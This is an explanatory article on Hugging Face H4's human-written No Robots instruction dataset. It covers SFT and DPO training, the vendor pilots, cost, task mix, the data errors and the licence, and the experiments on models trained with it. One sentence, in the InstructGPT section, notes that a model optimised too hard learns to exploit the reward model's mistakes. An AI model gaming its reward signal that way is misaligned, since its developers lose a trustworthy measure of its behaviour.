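# No Robots: Hugging Face H4's Human-Written Instruction Dataset

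## Why a human-written instruction dataset was made

No Robots is a set of 10,000 English instructions and answers, all written by people, for training language models to do what a user asks. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts openly shared AI models and datasets, released it on 10 November 2023 and announced it in *The Alignment Handbook* (2023), a public collection of training code, together with the code for a small chat model called Zephyr. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots*, the page that documents the data, lists six authors: Nazneen Rajani, Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching, Nathan Lambert, Alexander M. Rush and Thomas Wolf. Its tagline is "Look Ma, an instruction dataset that wasn't generated by GPTs!" GPTs are OpenAI's language models, and the joke is that they had generated much of the open training data of 2023. Zephyr, which the same people had released in October,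 was trained on such data.

All six belonged to a team called H4, short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy" (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). Rajani described the team's aim in a Stanford CS25 lecture that autumn, *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*. H4 would start with an openly available model, leaving the expensive early training to others, and publicly reproduce the steps OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant. No Robots came from H4's work on the first of those steps.

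### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, which prepares it poorly for following instructions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports that plain GPT-3, when given instructions, mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), usually known as the InstructGPT paper, describes OpenAI's remedy. The company hired about 40 contractors and had them write demonstrations, the answers a good assistant ought to give, for about 13,000 prompts. It then trained GPT-3 further on these prompts and answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

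In the next stage, the contractors ranked model-written answers instead of writing their own, with four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is quicker than writing and yields a lot of information, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used this preference data to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The model is trained to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher number than the other.

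The last stage, reinforcement learning, needed no new human writing. The assistant answered prompts from a pool of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. A penalty kept the assistant close to the SFT model, because a model optimized too strongly for reward learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The contractors preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. A dataset like No Robots serves only the SFT stage, so nobody should expect it to produce the whole improvement. But the later stages depend on SFT. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped it, their model could not learn from preferences at all.

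H4 replaced the reward model and PPO with a shortcut when it trained Zephyr. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method, known as DPO, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra. For any reward function one can write down the model that earns the most reward without straying far from its starting point. Rearranged, the same equation expresses the reward through the model itself. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's reward is a constant β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since training began. Two answers to one prompt share the leftover term, so it cancels in the comparison, and what remains is a loss that a computer can evaluate directly:

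$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.626 with β at 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used.

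### What supervised fine-tuning copies

The loss for SFT is simpler. Write x for the instruction and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the demonstration. Then

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position in the answer, the model receives the instruction and the answer up to that point, and it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token the writer actually used, averaged over the answer.

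If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, about 0.77. The second token contributes most, so training can lower the loss most by raising that token's probability. Raising it to 0.5 would reduce the loss to about 0.54.

Suppose the second token begins a clumsy phrase, and the model had put most of the remaining 0.75 probability on a better one. Training still moves probability towards the clumsy phrase, because the loss doesn't measure truth, usefulness or good prose. It falls only when the writer's own tokens become more likely. The end of an answer is also a token to predict, so a model trained on short answers learns to stop early. Whoever writes the demonstrations therefore shapes the style and length of the model's answers, intentionally or not.

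Tunstall and colleagues at H4 first trained their model on all of UltraChat, a large collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT. The model tended to capitalise words wrongly and to open answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. Only about 5% of the data had the capitalisation fault. The team had to correct the capitalisation and filter out the unwanted replies before training again.

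Resembling the writers is not the same as pleasing readers. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after a single pass through the demonstrations, a sign that their SFT models were overfitting. They still trained for 16 passes because the extra training raised human ratings. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a good assistant, and anyone judging a set of demonstrations has to look at what the trained model writes.

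### The instruction data of early 2023

When H4 began, most of the instruction data an open team could download was synthetic, meaning that a language model had produced it. Self-Instruct had set the pattern in December 2022. Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. Their program repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and had it write more. The program discarded new instructions that were too similar to existing ones and had GPT-3 supply the inputs and answers. This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

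One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples GPT-3 had generated and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this output still raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen language tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. The researchers think even the wrong answers helped because most had the right format, which was a good part of what GPT-3 lacked.

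Others scaled the idea up. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) reached 240,670 instructions from 15 hand-made examples, about an hour of human work. The Alpaca project drew 52,000 pairs from a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. In May 2023, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one of them playing the user.

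Two large efforts to collect human-written instruction data appeared in April 2023. The software company Databricks recruited about 5,000 of its employees to help write the data for its model Dolly 2.0. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, puts the total at 15,000 pairs. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi explained the purpose of these demonstrations, saying, "We're trying to show the model how to behave." According to the TensorFlow catalogue entry for the data, Databricks also borrowed several of its task types from InstructGPT. The other effort, OpenAssistant, relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people. A small number of enthusiasts wrote a significant share of the messages, and the organisers admit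 that some contributors may have used automated tools.

Wang and colleagues said that human-written instruction data was short on quantity, diversity and creativity. Kilcher and colleagues said that synthetic data was also short on creativity, as well as complexity and quality, because it relied on a fixed list of instruction types.

Both complaints can be right, since they concern different things. The human data that Wang and colleagues had in mind consisted largely of standard research exercises with instructions attached, which cover a narrow range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues had measured how narrow that range was. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When they trained GPT-3 on two big collections of research exercises, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to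 the resulting models nearly four times out of five. This is an argument about which tasks a dataset contains, and it does not settle whether a person or a machine should write the answers.

### Why H4 paid for human writing

Rajani said in the Stanford CS25 lecture that H4 decided to buy human-written instruction data in January or February 2023, before Dolly, OpenAssistant or UltraChat had come out. Little instruction data existed then, and most of it was synthetic. The team wanted an open copy of the InstructGPT recipe, which began with people writing the answers, so it chose human writing too. H4 also copied OpenAI's mix of tasks and commissioned the work from an outside vendor.

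Rajani called humans "inefficient and expensive", but the team could accept the expense because it had concluded from earlier papers that a dataset needed tens of thousands of examples at most, and that the benefit flattened out after a few thousand good ones. Smaller companies could afford to pay people to write ten thousand examples, whereas only the largest could have paid for a million.

Distillation also has limits. Tunstall and colleagues, who used it themselves, noted that distilled models had improved on many tasks without matching their teachers' performance. Human demonstrations at least do not tie a model to the habits of one chatbot.

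Still, when H4 ordered the dataset, its view that human-written data would be of higher quality was a judgement. Rajani said that manually created data should not be underestimated, but she reported no trial in which the team had compared human and synthetic answers to the same instructions before paying for the dataset. The strongest reason for making it is more modest, which is that testing whether the InstructGPT recipe works in the open required human-written demonstrations like those OpenAI had collected.

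### Model judges, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

The resulting models were also hard to test, because there is no answer key for "write a short story" and human ratings are slow and costly. Open teams therefore turned to model judges, language models that score or compare answers in place of people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, one of the standard tests. It has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a prepared follow-up, and GPT-4 scores every reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval uses 805 single questions and reports how often a model judge prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

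Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Model judges have since become routine, and *FairJudge* (2026) names MT-Bench among the frameworks that established them. But a high average agreement can hide consistent biases. When GPT-4 was shown two nearly identical answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and when its verdict changed, it usually favored whichever answer came first.

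A model could also raise its AlpacaEval score just by writing more, until *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction came too late for the first models trained on No Robots.

If GPT-4 favours text like its own, models trained on human-written data may be at a disadvantage when it is the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but they had too little data to call this a bias. Hugging Face states the preference more firmly in the dataset card. It recommends testing models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but warns that the judges in both tests prefer models distilled from GPTs, so models trained on No Robots may score lower.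 It therefore recommends also submitting models to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the responses.

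## How the data was commissioned, what it contains and how it is licensed

H4 decided to buy 10,000 human-written examples. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Rajani said the team also had to choose how many examples of each task to order, how long the prompts should be, and who should write them.

H4 preferred to pay a company that already managed a workforce rather than recruit its own writers on Upwork or Mechanical Turk, two online marketplaces for freelance work. It ran pilots with three such companies before ordering the data.

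### The vendor pilots

Two of the candidates were Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's managed labelling service. An automatic transcript of the lecture garbles the remaining name as "search" and "SERT", apparently meaning Surge AI, another labelling company. H4 did try Surge for something, because its public files include *surge-pm-pilot* alongside *scale-pm-pilot* (2023), which Rajani uploaded on 20 March 2023. Going by their names, both files come from pilots for preference data, which H4 was also buying.

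For the demonstrations, H4 compared the pilots by prompt length, using InstructGPT's prompts as the benchmark. Those ran up to 2,048 tokens, the usual limit on a model's input at the time. Amazon's longest prompt was 1,036 tokens, but its average was only 54. Scale's prompts were very short. Surge's averaged 104 tokens, with a maximum of 500. Rajani said the team chose Surge because its prompt lengths varied less and were closer to the range the team expected.

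This reason is weaker than it sounds. Ouyang and colleagues report that the prompts in their SFT training set averaged 408 tokens, with a standard deviation of 433. The data H4 wanted to copy therefore varied widely in prompt length, and its average was about four times Surge's 104. But OpenAI's method inflated its average. Its contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI then built many training prompts from it by sampling different sets of the examples. The prompts in the demonstration data that came from real customers averaged 153 tokens, and Surge's average looks reasonable by comparison. Rajani put the average for the full delivery at 211.

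Nobody at H4 knew yet how much prompt length mattered. In the abstract for a workshop talk later that year, *Manual curation vs. AI distillation*, Rajani wrote that the effect of such choices on the trained model was still unclear.

### Who wrote the answers

H4 asked for annotators based in the United States. Rajani described a group evenly split by gender and aged 19 to 62, whose education ranged from technical degrees to PhDs. Those with PhDs mainly worked on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

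Rajani said the choice of an American workforce was also copied from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had seemed to prefer one. But in a voluntary survey answered by 19 of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors, Ouyang and colleagues found that 17% gave their nationality as American, while 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. The survey is small, and nationality is not the same as residence, but the share of Americans was probably higher among the No Robots writers than among the OpenAI contractors whose work the dataset imitates.

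H4 also worked less directly with its writers than OpenAI did. OpenAI screened candidates partly by grading answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, and its researchers took questions from the contractors in a shared chat room. In *non-commercial license*, a discussion on the dataset's web page, a team member explained that H4 had not hired the annotators directly, but had told the vendor which mix of tasks it wanted and that it didn't want any LLM-generated outputs.

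The name No Robots is accurate only if the annotators obeyed that instruction. ChatGPT was already free to use when H4 commissioned the data, and paid annotators could have been tempted to paste in its output. OpenAssistant's organisers acknowledged this risk with their own volunteers. Hugging Face's dataset card describes no check for machine-written text. This is not evidence that anyone cheated, but "human-written" here means that H4 asked for human writing and trusted the vendor to supply it.

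In the same discussion, the team member declined to name the vendor, which had asked for anonymity. Shortly before the release, Rajani said at Stanford that H4 had bought 10,000 instruction-and-answer pairs from a company transcribed as "search". Because the size and the task mix she described match No Robots, these pairs are almost certainly that dataset, which would make Surge the anonymous vendor. This is an inference, and it depends partly on reading "search" as a transcription error for "Surge".

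### What it cost

When asked at the end of the lecture what Zephyr had cost, Rajani said that training had taken four hours on 16 A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and guessed that this came to less than $50, or under 78 cents an hour for each chip. H4 had spent about half a million dollars on human data from its vendors.

That half million was not the price of No Robots alone, because it also covered 20,000 dialogues of preference data. Each dialogue ran to about four turns. At every turn, an annotator wrote a prompt, received two answers from H4's current model, and marked which was better and by how much. Rajani did not say how the money was split between the dialogues and the demonstrations. The demonstrations averaged at most about $50 each, and that assumes the dialogues cost nothing.

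Comparing the $50 for Zephyr with the half a million dollars for No Robots also overstates the difference, because the first figure covers computing and the second covers data. Training a model on No Robots is cheap too. The $50 excludes what others paid to produce Zephyr's data, which included the ChatGPT conversations in UltraChat and the model answers and GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Rajani did not know whether the makers of those datasets had reported their costs. H4 downloaded the datasets without bearing those costs, as anyone can now do with No Robots.

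She still thought synthetic data was much more cost-efficient, and that is very likely true for a team starting from nothing. However, the ratio of $500,000 to $50 does not measure the size of the saving.

### The task mix

H4 based the number of examples in each category on the table of use cases in the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.). The counts below come from Hugging Face, and the percentages come from that paper.

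| Category | Examples in No Robots | Share of InstructGPT prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generation | 4,560 | 45.6% |
| Open QA | 1,240 | 12.4% |
| Brainstorm | 1,120 | 11.2% |
| Chat | 850 | 8.4% |
| Rewrite | 660 | 6.6% |
| Summarize | 420 | 4.2% |
| Coding | 350 | none (OpenAI had "Other", 3.5%) |
| Classify | 350 | 3.5% |
| Closed QA | 260 | 2.6% |
| Extract | 190 | 1.9% |

The generation category covers open-ended writing, such as stories and emails. In open QA, the model must answer a question from general knowledge, while in closed QA it answers from a passage in the prompt. In extract tasks, it picks out particular items from a text.

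The category counts match OpenAI's percentages almost exactly. Because of rounding, the published percentages add up to only 99.9%, and H4 seems to have given the ten leftover examples to Chat. The categories in No Robots therefore look like quotas set before the writing began. At OpenAI, contractors applied the categories as labels to existing prompts, most of which customers had sent for their own purposes. Quotas can reproduce how often people request each type of task but not what they request, because annotators filling a quota invent tasks rather than ask for something they need.

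Also, the percentages describe the prompts that OpenAI used for ranking answers, whereas No Robots is supposed to correspond to OpenAI's demonstrations. Contractors wrote 89% of the demonstration prompts in the training set (11,295 of 12,725). Ouyang and colleagues don't break the demonstration prompts down by category, but they labelled 27% of them as closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information in the prompt. The figure for the ranking prompts was 19%, which suggests that the two sets differ. No Robots therefore follows what OpenAI's customers asked for, and it may differ noticeably from the demonstrations on which OpenAI trained its model.

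H4 replaced OpenAI's "Other" category with coding. Rajani said the team could not tell what OpenAI had put under "Other". One sample prompt in the InstructGPT appendix, for example, is just the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times. H4's coding tasks combine code with ordinary language, such as debugging a program or asking for clarification about one. The 350 coding examples can show a model what an answer about code should look like, but they are far too few to teach it much programming.

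### What a record looks like

Hugging Face divides the data into 9,500 examples for training and 500 for testing. Each record has four fields: "prompt" holds the task, "prompt_id" holds a unique identifier, "category" holds one of the ten labels from the table, and "messages" holds the whole exchange as a list. Each message has a role, which is "user" for the person asking, "assistant" for the answer, or sometimes "system" for instructions that apply to the entire conversation. Most records contain one request and one answer.

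The example on the dataset card is one of the longer ones, from the Chat category. Its system message describes Bunny, a chatbot that stutters and is timid and unsure of its answers. The user first asks, "When was the Libary [sic] of Alexandria burned down?" Bunny stammers that it thinks it was 48 BC, but isn't sure, and apologises. The user then asks who founded Coca-Cola and when the rapper Loyle Carner's debut album came out. Bunny answers John Pemberton and January 2017, warning each time that it may be wrong.

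The misspelling "Libary" is probably harmless because it is in the user's message, and the SFT loss is computed only on the assistant's answers. The model gets practice answering people who misspell words. The stutter is in the assistant's messages, so the model learns to produce it, but only after a system message with that instruction. An example like this teaches a model to play an assigned character, which is a different skill from getting the date right.

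Bunny may also explain why chat prompts were among the shortest in H4's data, which Rajani said in the lecture had surprised her. In OpenAI's data they were among the longest, averaging 386 tokens. The H4 team noticed the difference only after it had started training models. In Bunny's record, the "prompt" field contains the 14-word system message, and all three questions appear only under "messages". OpenAI's customers submitted each prompt as a single text, which could include the whole conversation so far. If H4 measured only the "prompt" field, its chats would look short however long they were. Rajani did not say how the team had measured them.

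### Errors and gaps in the documentation

Some of the longer conversations are broken. In *Merged content in messages*, another discussion on the dataset's page, the user thomlake listed 15 faulty records. thomlake found them by searching for conversations that did not fit the expected pattern of an optional system message followed by alternating user and assistant messages.

One of them features Meryl, an overly enthusiastic chatbot that recommends *Murder on the Orient Express*. The user's reply that they have already read it is attached to the end of Meryl's message, after the label "User;". The roles are reversed from then on, so Meryl's next recommendation appears as a user message and the user's "Nope, I've read that one too" appears as an answer for the model to imitate.

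An annotator probably typed the conversation as one continuous text with a label before each speaker, and the program that split it up probably looked for "User:" and missed the label mistyped with a semicolon. Another identifier on thomlake's list is the value that SHA-256, a standard function for turning any text into a fixed-length code, gives for an empty text. If H4 made its identifiers by applying that function to the prompts, this record has an empty prompt.

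Fifteen records are 0.15% of the dataset, a far smaller share than the capitalisation fault affected in Zephyr's data, so these errors are unlikely to have changed any model much. But thomlake's search could find only errors that disturbed the order of the speakers. If two neighbouring labels were both mistyped, the turns could still alternate, and the search would miss the error.

Another user found the same fault when a training program issued warnings, and corrected about ten entries by hand in a converted copy, *no-robots-sharegpt*. H4 uploaded the dataset again on 18 April 2024, but the history in Hugging Face's *no_robots* (2023) describes the change only as "Upload dataset", so it is unclear whether the team fixed anything.

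The data may contain other kinds of error as well. One commenter in *non-commercial license* complained of "numerous errors" but gave no examples, so the complaint is weak evidence about quality. The commenter had come to report the errors, but decided to discard the dataset after seeing that it was closed to commercial use.

The dataset card has little information for judging the data's quality. Ten of its headings, including those for the annotators, the annotation process, personal information and biases, have only the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" beneath them. Rajani's lecture supplies some of what is missing, but not how many people wrote the answers, what they earned, what written guidance they had or whether anyone reviewed their work. The No Robots demonstrations are public, but very little is known about the people who wrote them. OpenAI published excerpts from its labelling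 instructions and a survey of its contractors, but not the contractors' demonstrations.

### The licence

Hugging Face released No Robots under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy, share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source.

Users objected to the licence almost at once. Several asked for a permissive one, and one pointed out that OpenAssistant's data came with Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A team member replied in *non-commercial license* that H4 would have liked a permissive licence too, but that the vendor had required the restriction as a condition of making the data public. The team member didn't say why, but the vendor probably wanted to keep selling similar data to other customers. The same person told users that they could buy such datasets from the vendors named in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama papers.

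Rajani told the Stanford CS25 audience that licensing also limited what people could build and sell with data generated by other companies' models. Companies could avoid that problem by using human-written datasets such as Dolly or OpenAssistant, but No Robots had its own restriction on commercial use.

The licence defines non-commercial use as use not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. This definition applies whoever the user is, so a company may study the data in research that isn't aimed at a product, but a university may not sell copies. The restriction also covers reformatted copies, such as *no-robots-sharegpt*, which has the same licence.

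The licence's effect on models trained on No Robots is less clear. One user asked whether such a model would also have to be non-commercial. The team member, who cautioned that they were not a lawyer, answered that "the prevailing view until now" treated a model's licence as independent of the datasets used to train it. That answer describes common practice and applies only to the terms for releasing a finished model.

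To train a commercial product on the data, a company must copy it, and the licence permits copying only for non-commercial purposes. The licence doesn't apply where copyright law already allows a use without permission, as fair use does in the United States. Unless training falls under such an exception, the company lacks permission to make the copy, whatever licence it later puts on the model. The licence terms, which Creative Commons published in 2013, don't mention trained models, so they leave open whether a model's weights count as an adaptation of the text.

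## What models trained on the data showed

H4 trained models on its 10,000 human-written pairs before releasing the dataset. Rajani described the results in the Stanford CS25 lecture, but she mostly said which model had done better and rarely by how much.

### Llama 2 and two smaller datasets

The base model was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. H4 compared the effect of its data with the effects of two much smaller sets. One was LIMA, 1,000 carefully chosen examples that Meta had used to argue that a little good data is enough to make a chatbot. The other was the 500 longest examples from OpenAssistant.

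Four of the tests were multiple-choice benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The model trained on H4's data did slightly better than the other two on all of these except TruthfulQA. But to Rajani's surprise, GPT-4 gave higher scores on MT-Bench to the models trained on LIMA and OpenAssistant, although they were trained on a tenth as much data or less.

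The low score has to come from either the data H4 bought or how H4 trained on it. GPT-4, the judge, may favour text like its own, but people also wrote the answers in LIMA and OpenAssistant, so a bias against human writing should have lowered all three models' scores.

The loss on MT-Bench matters more than the small wins on the leaderboard, even though MT-Bench is a small test. The leaderboard's multiple-choice tests mainly measure what a model learned before fine-tuning, and nearly half of No Robots is open-ended writing. MT-Bench is closer to what the data is supposed to teach.

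### Did length explain it?

Rajani suspected that length explained the results. H4's data averaged 211 tokens, the OpenAssistant selection almost twice that, and LIMA about twice. She called these prompt lengths but discussed the results in terms of longer and shorter responses, so it is unclear which she measured.

The size of the published data suggests that Rajani's figure of 211 tokens probably describes answers, not prompts. Hugging Face lists the 9,500 training records at about 16.5 million bytes, or an average of 1,737 bytes each. Each record stores its prompt twice, once in the "prompt" field and once in the conversation. At roughly four characters per token, two copies of a 211-token prompt would take up 1,688 bytes, leaving 49 bytes for the answer and everything else, but the identifier alone needs 64. If answers average 211 tokens, the remaining space fits prompts of about 100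 tokens, close to the 104 in Surge's pilot. Rajani's remark that the chats were unusually short may also describe answers.

H4 then kept the number of examples fixed and varied their length. This made little difference on the leaderboard, and HellaSwag scores differed only in the third digit. The exception was TruthfulQA, where models that wrote longer responses scored clearly higher. That fits the earlier comparison, in which models trained on the datasets with longer text scored higher on TruthfulQA.

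Length does not explain the MT-Bench result, though. GPT-4 scored the models trained on shorter examples slightly higher, which should have helped No Robots against LIMA and OpenAssistant. The finding is also in tension with Rajani's statement elsewhere in the lecture that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers as a judge. She said the difference in scores was small and the team needed to look into it further.

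### How many examples were enough

In another experiment, H4 trained on growing portions of the data, starting with 10%. Scores on the leaderboard levelled off very quickly, and on some tests they fell as H4 added more data. MT-Bench scores barely rose after about 4,000 examples, then declined slightly.

This agreed with the papers H4 had read before it placed the order. By these measures, H4 could have bought fewer than half as many examples. That conclusion depends on the tests, which could miss improvements in small categories. The full dataset contains only 190 extraction examples, so 40% of it includes about 76. Training on the other 114 might well improve extraction, but MT-Bench has only ten extraction questions and would hardly show the improvement.

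### Zephyr, the synthetic alternative

H4 did not use No Robots to train Zephyr, its best-known model of 2023. Tunstall and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on the roughly 200,000 UltraChat dialogues left after filtering. They then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always choosing the worst answer would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

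Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained on human feedback, scored 6.86 and won 92.7%. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, scored 7.94 and won 89.4%. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues also warned that AlpacaEval's questions may not represent real use.

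To find out which stage of training mattered, the team also trained Mistral 7B in four shorter ways, with a single pass through the data at each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

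Adding DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 points but the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 percentage points, well within the uncertainty of about 1.2 on each score. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large on both tests, while Rajani, in the Stanford CS25 lecture, called the combination only slightly better than SFT alone. The released model did better than the model in the last row because it went through the preference data three times.

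Training on better answers does not automatically produce a better model. GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback answers in the third row above the alternatives, but training a model to imitate them lowered both scores.

### Why the comparison says little about human writing

Zephyr did well with synthetic data, while the Llama 2 experiments with human-written data were mildly disappointing. The two projects differed in almost every other way too, so their results don't establish that the machine-written text was better.

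Zephyr probably started from a stronger base model than anything built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. According to Tunstall and colleagues, its base, Mistral 7B, matched Llama models of around 34 billion parameters on many tests. Zephyr also learned from about 20 times as many examples. UltraChat consists of conversations with several turns, whereas most No Robots records contain a single question and answer, and half of the replies in MT-Bench are answers to a follow-up question. Zephyr also went through a DPO stage, which the No Robots models that Rajani described did not. Its score after SFT alone, 6.64, would be a fairer comparison, but using it removes only that difference. The judge was GPT-4, which may favour models trained on chatbot output.

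Researchers could run a simple, proper test by training two copies of one base model on the No Robots prompts with identical settings, one with the human answers and the other with answers from a language model. Human readers could then compare the results without knowing which model produced which. No such experiment seems to have been published, which is odd because the human answers, the expensive half of the data, are free to download for research.

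Several studies have partly isolated the effect of human-written data. *Under the Surface* (2024) trained Llama 2 separately on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets. Two were human-made, Dolly and Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They produced better models than the two synthetic datasets, Self-Instruct and a cleaned version of Alpaca. In 50 test answers that the researchers checked by hand, the models trained on synthetic data also made up significantly more information. The comparison held dataset size and base model constant, but the prompts differed. The synthetic data was also weak by later standards, since many of the Self-Instruct answers were wrong.

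*Unnatural Instructions*, by contrast, found that its noisy synthetic data trained models about as well as manually curated datasets did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces that paper's comparison with Super-Natural Instructions at equal dataset sizes and describes the results as comparable. Super-Natural Instructions, which is human-made, therefore clearly beat one kind of synthetic data and roughly tied with another. Synthetic data varies too much in quality for a general answer about how it compares with human-written data.

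For *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on many datasets and found that those that took more human effort generally gave better results. To compare instructions while keeping the writer of the answers constant, they then had GPT-4o-mini answer 100,000 instructions drawn from existing datasets, some of which had taken a lot of human effort and some little. Their own fully automatic dataset, with answers from the same model, still did 7.7% better. This is evidence that people need not write the instructions, but it doesn't test whether people should write the answers.

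*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to a controlled comparison of human-written and model-written answers as training data. Two different models answered the same 453,889 instructions, which people had typed to chatbots, so only the answers varied. The comparison would also need a set of answers written by people, which would be enormously expensive at that scale. No Robots already has human-written answers, so it lacks only the model-written ones, which are cheap to produce.

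The most direct evidence on replacing human text with synthetic text comes from narrower tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) replaced growing shares of human-written training data with synthetic data. Replacing the first 90% often reduced performance less than replacing the last 10%, and keeping 2.5% human data was measurably better than keeping none. These results may not hold for general assistants, because questions about a passage usually have a short correct answer, unlike requests for a story. If they do hold, a small human-written dataset could be worth including in a large synthetic mix.

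### An experiment on the order of the examples

In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B in separate runs on No Robots and on about 6,000 synthetic conversations with GPT-4. They tested each model on examples held back from its own dataset, so the losses don't show whether human or synthetic data is better for training. A lower loss on one dataset could simply mean that its text is easier to predict.

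They tested whether the order of training examples matters. They set aside 200 No Robots examples as a test set and converted every example, instruction and answer together, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test example, a program picked the most similar training example. These picks formed the first batch, and the program repeated the process with the remaining examples until it had used up the training data. They then trained one model on the most similar examples first, another on the most similar examples last, and a third on all the examples in random order.

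The loss on the test examples fell fastest, and to the lowest level, when the most similar examples came first. The opposite order did worst. All three models saw the same text, so the order must explain the difference. Part of the effect may be due to the training schedule, because He and colleagues gradually reduced the size of the model's adjustments, which gave earlier examples more influence than later ones.

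This helps explain how fine-tuning works, but it isn't a method for building a better assistant, because the sorting requires knowing the test in advance. In a separate experiment on conventional language tasks, He and colleagues found that scores rose from about 15 to more than 35 after only 160 examples. That is consistent with H4's finding that most of the improvement comes from the first part of a dataset.

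### One percent of a larger mix

Since 2023, developers have mostly used No Robots as a small part of larger training mixes. The best-documented example is in *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Its first author, Nathan Lambert, is also one of No Robots' six authors. The team reviewed public datasets by hand and chose No Robots for diversity, because its expert annotators had covered a broad range of open-ended tasks.

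Tülu 3's SFT mix of 939,344 examples included all 9,500 No Robots training examples, or 1.0% of the total. The Tülu 3 team generally kept existing answers written by people or leading models, so the model was trained on the annotators' own words. The team then reused the prompts for DPO, where models wrote the competing answers. It therefore had human and model answers to many of the same prompts, but used them at different stages and did not compare them.

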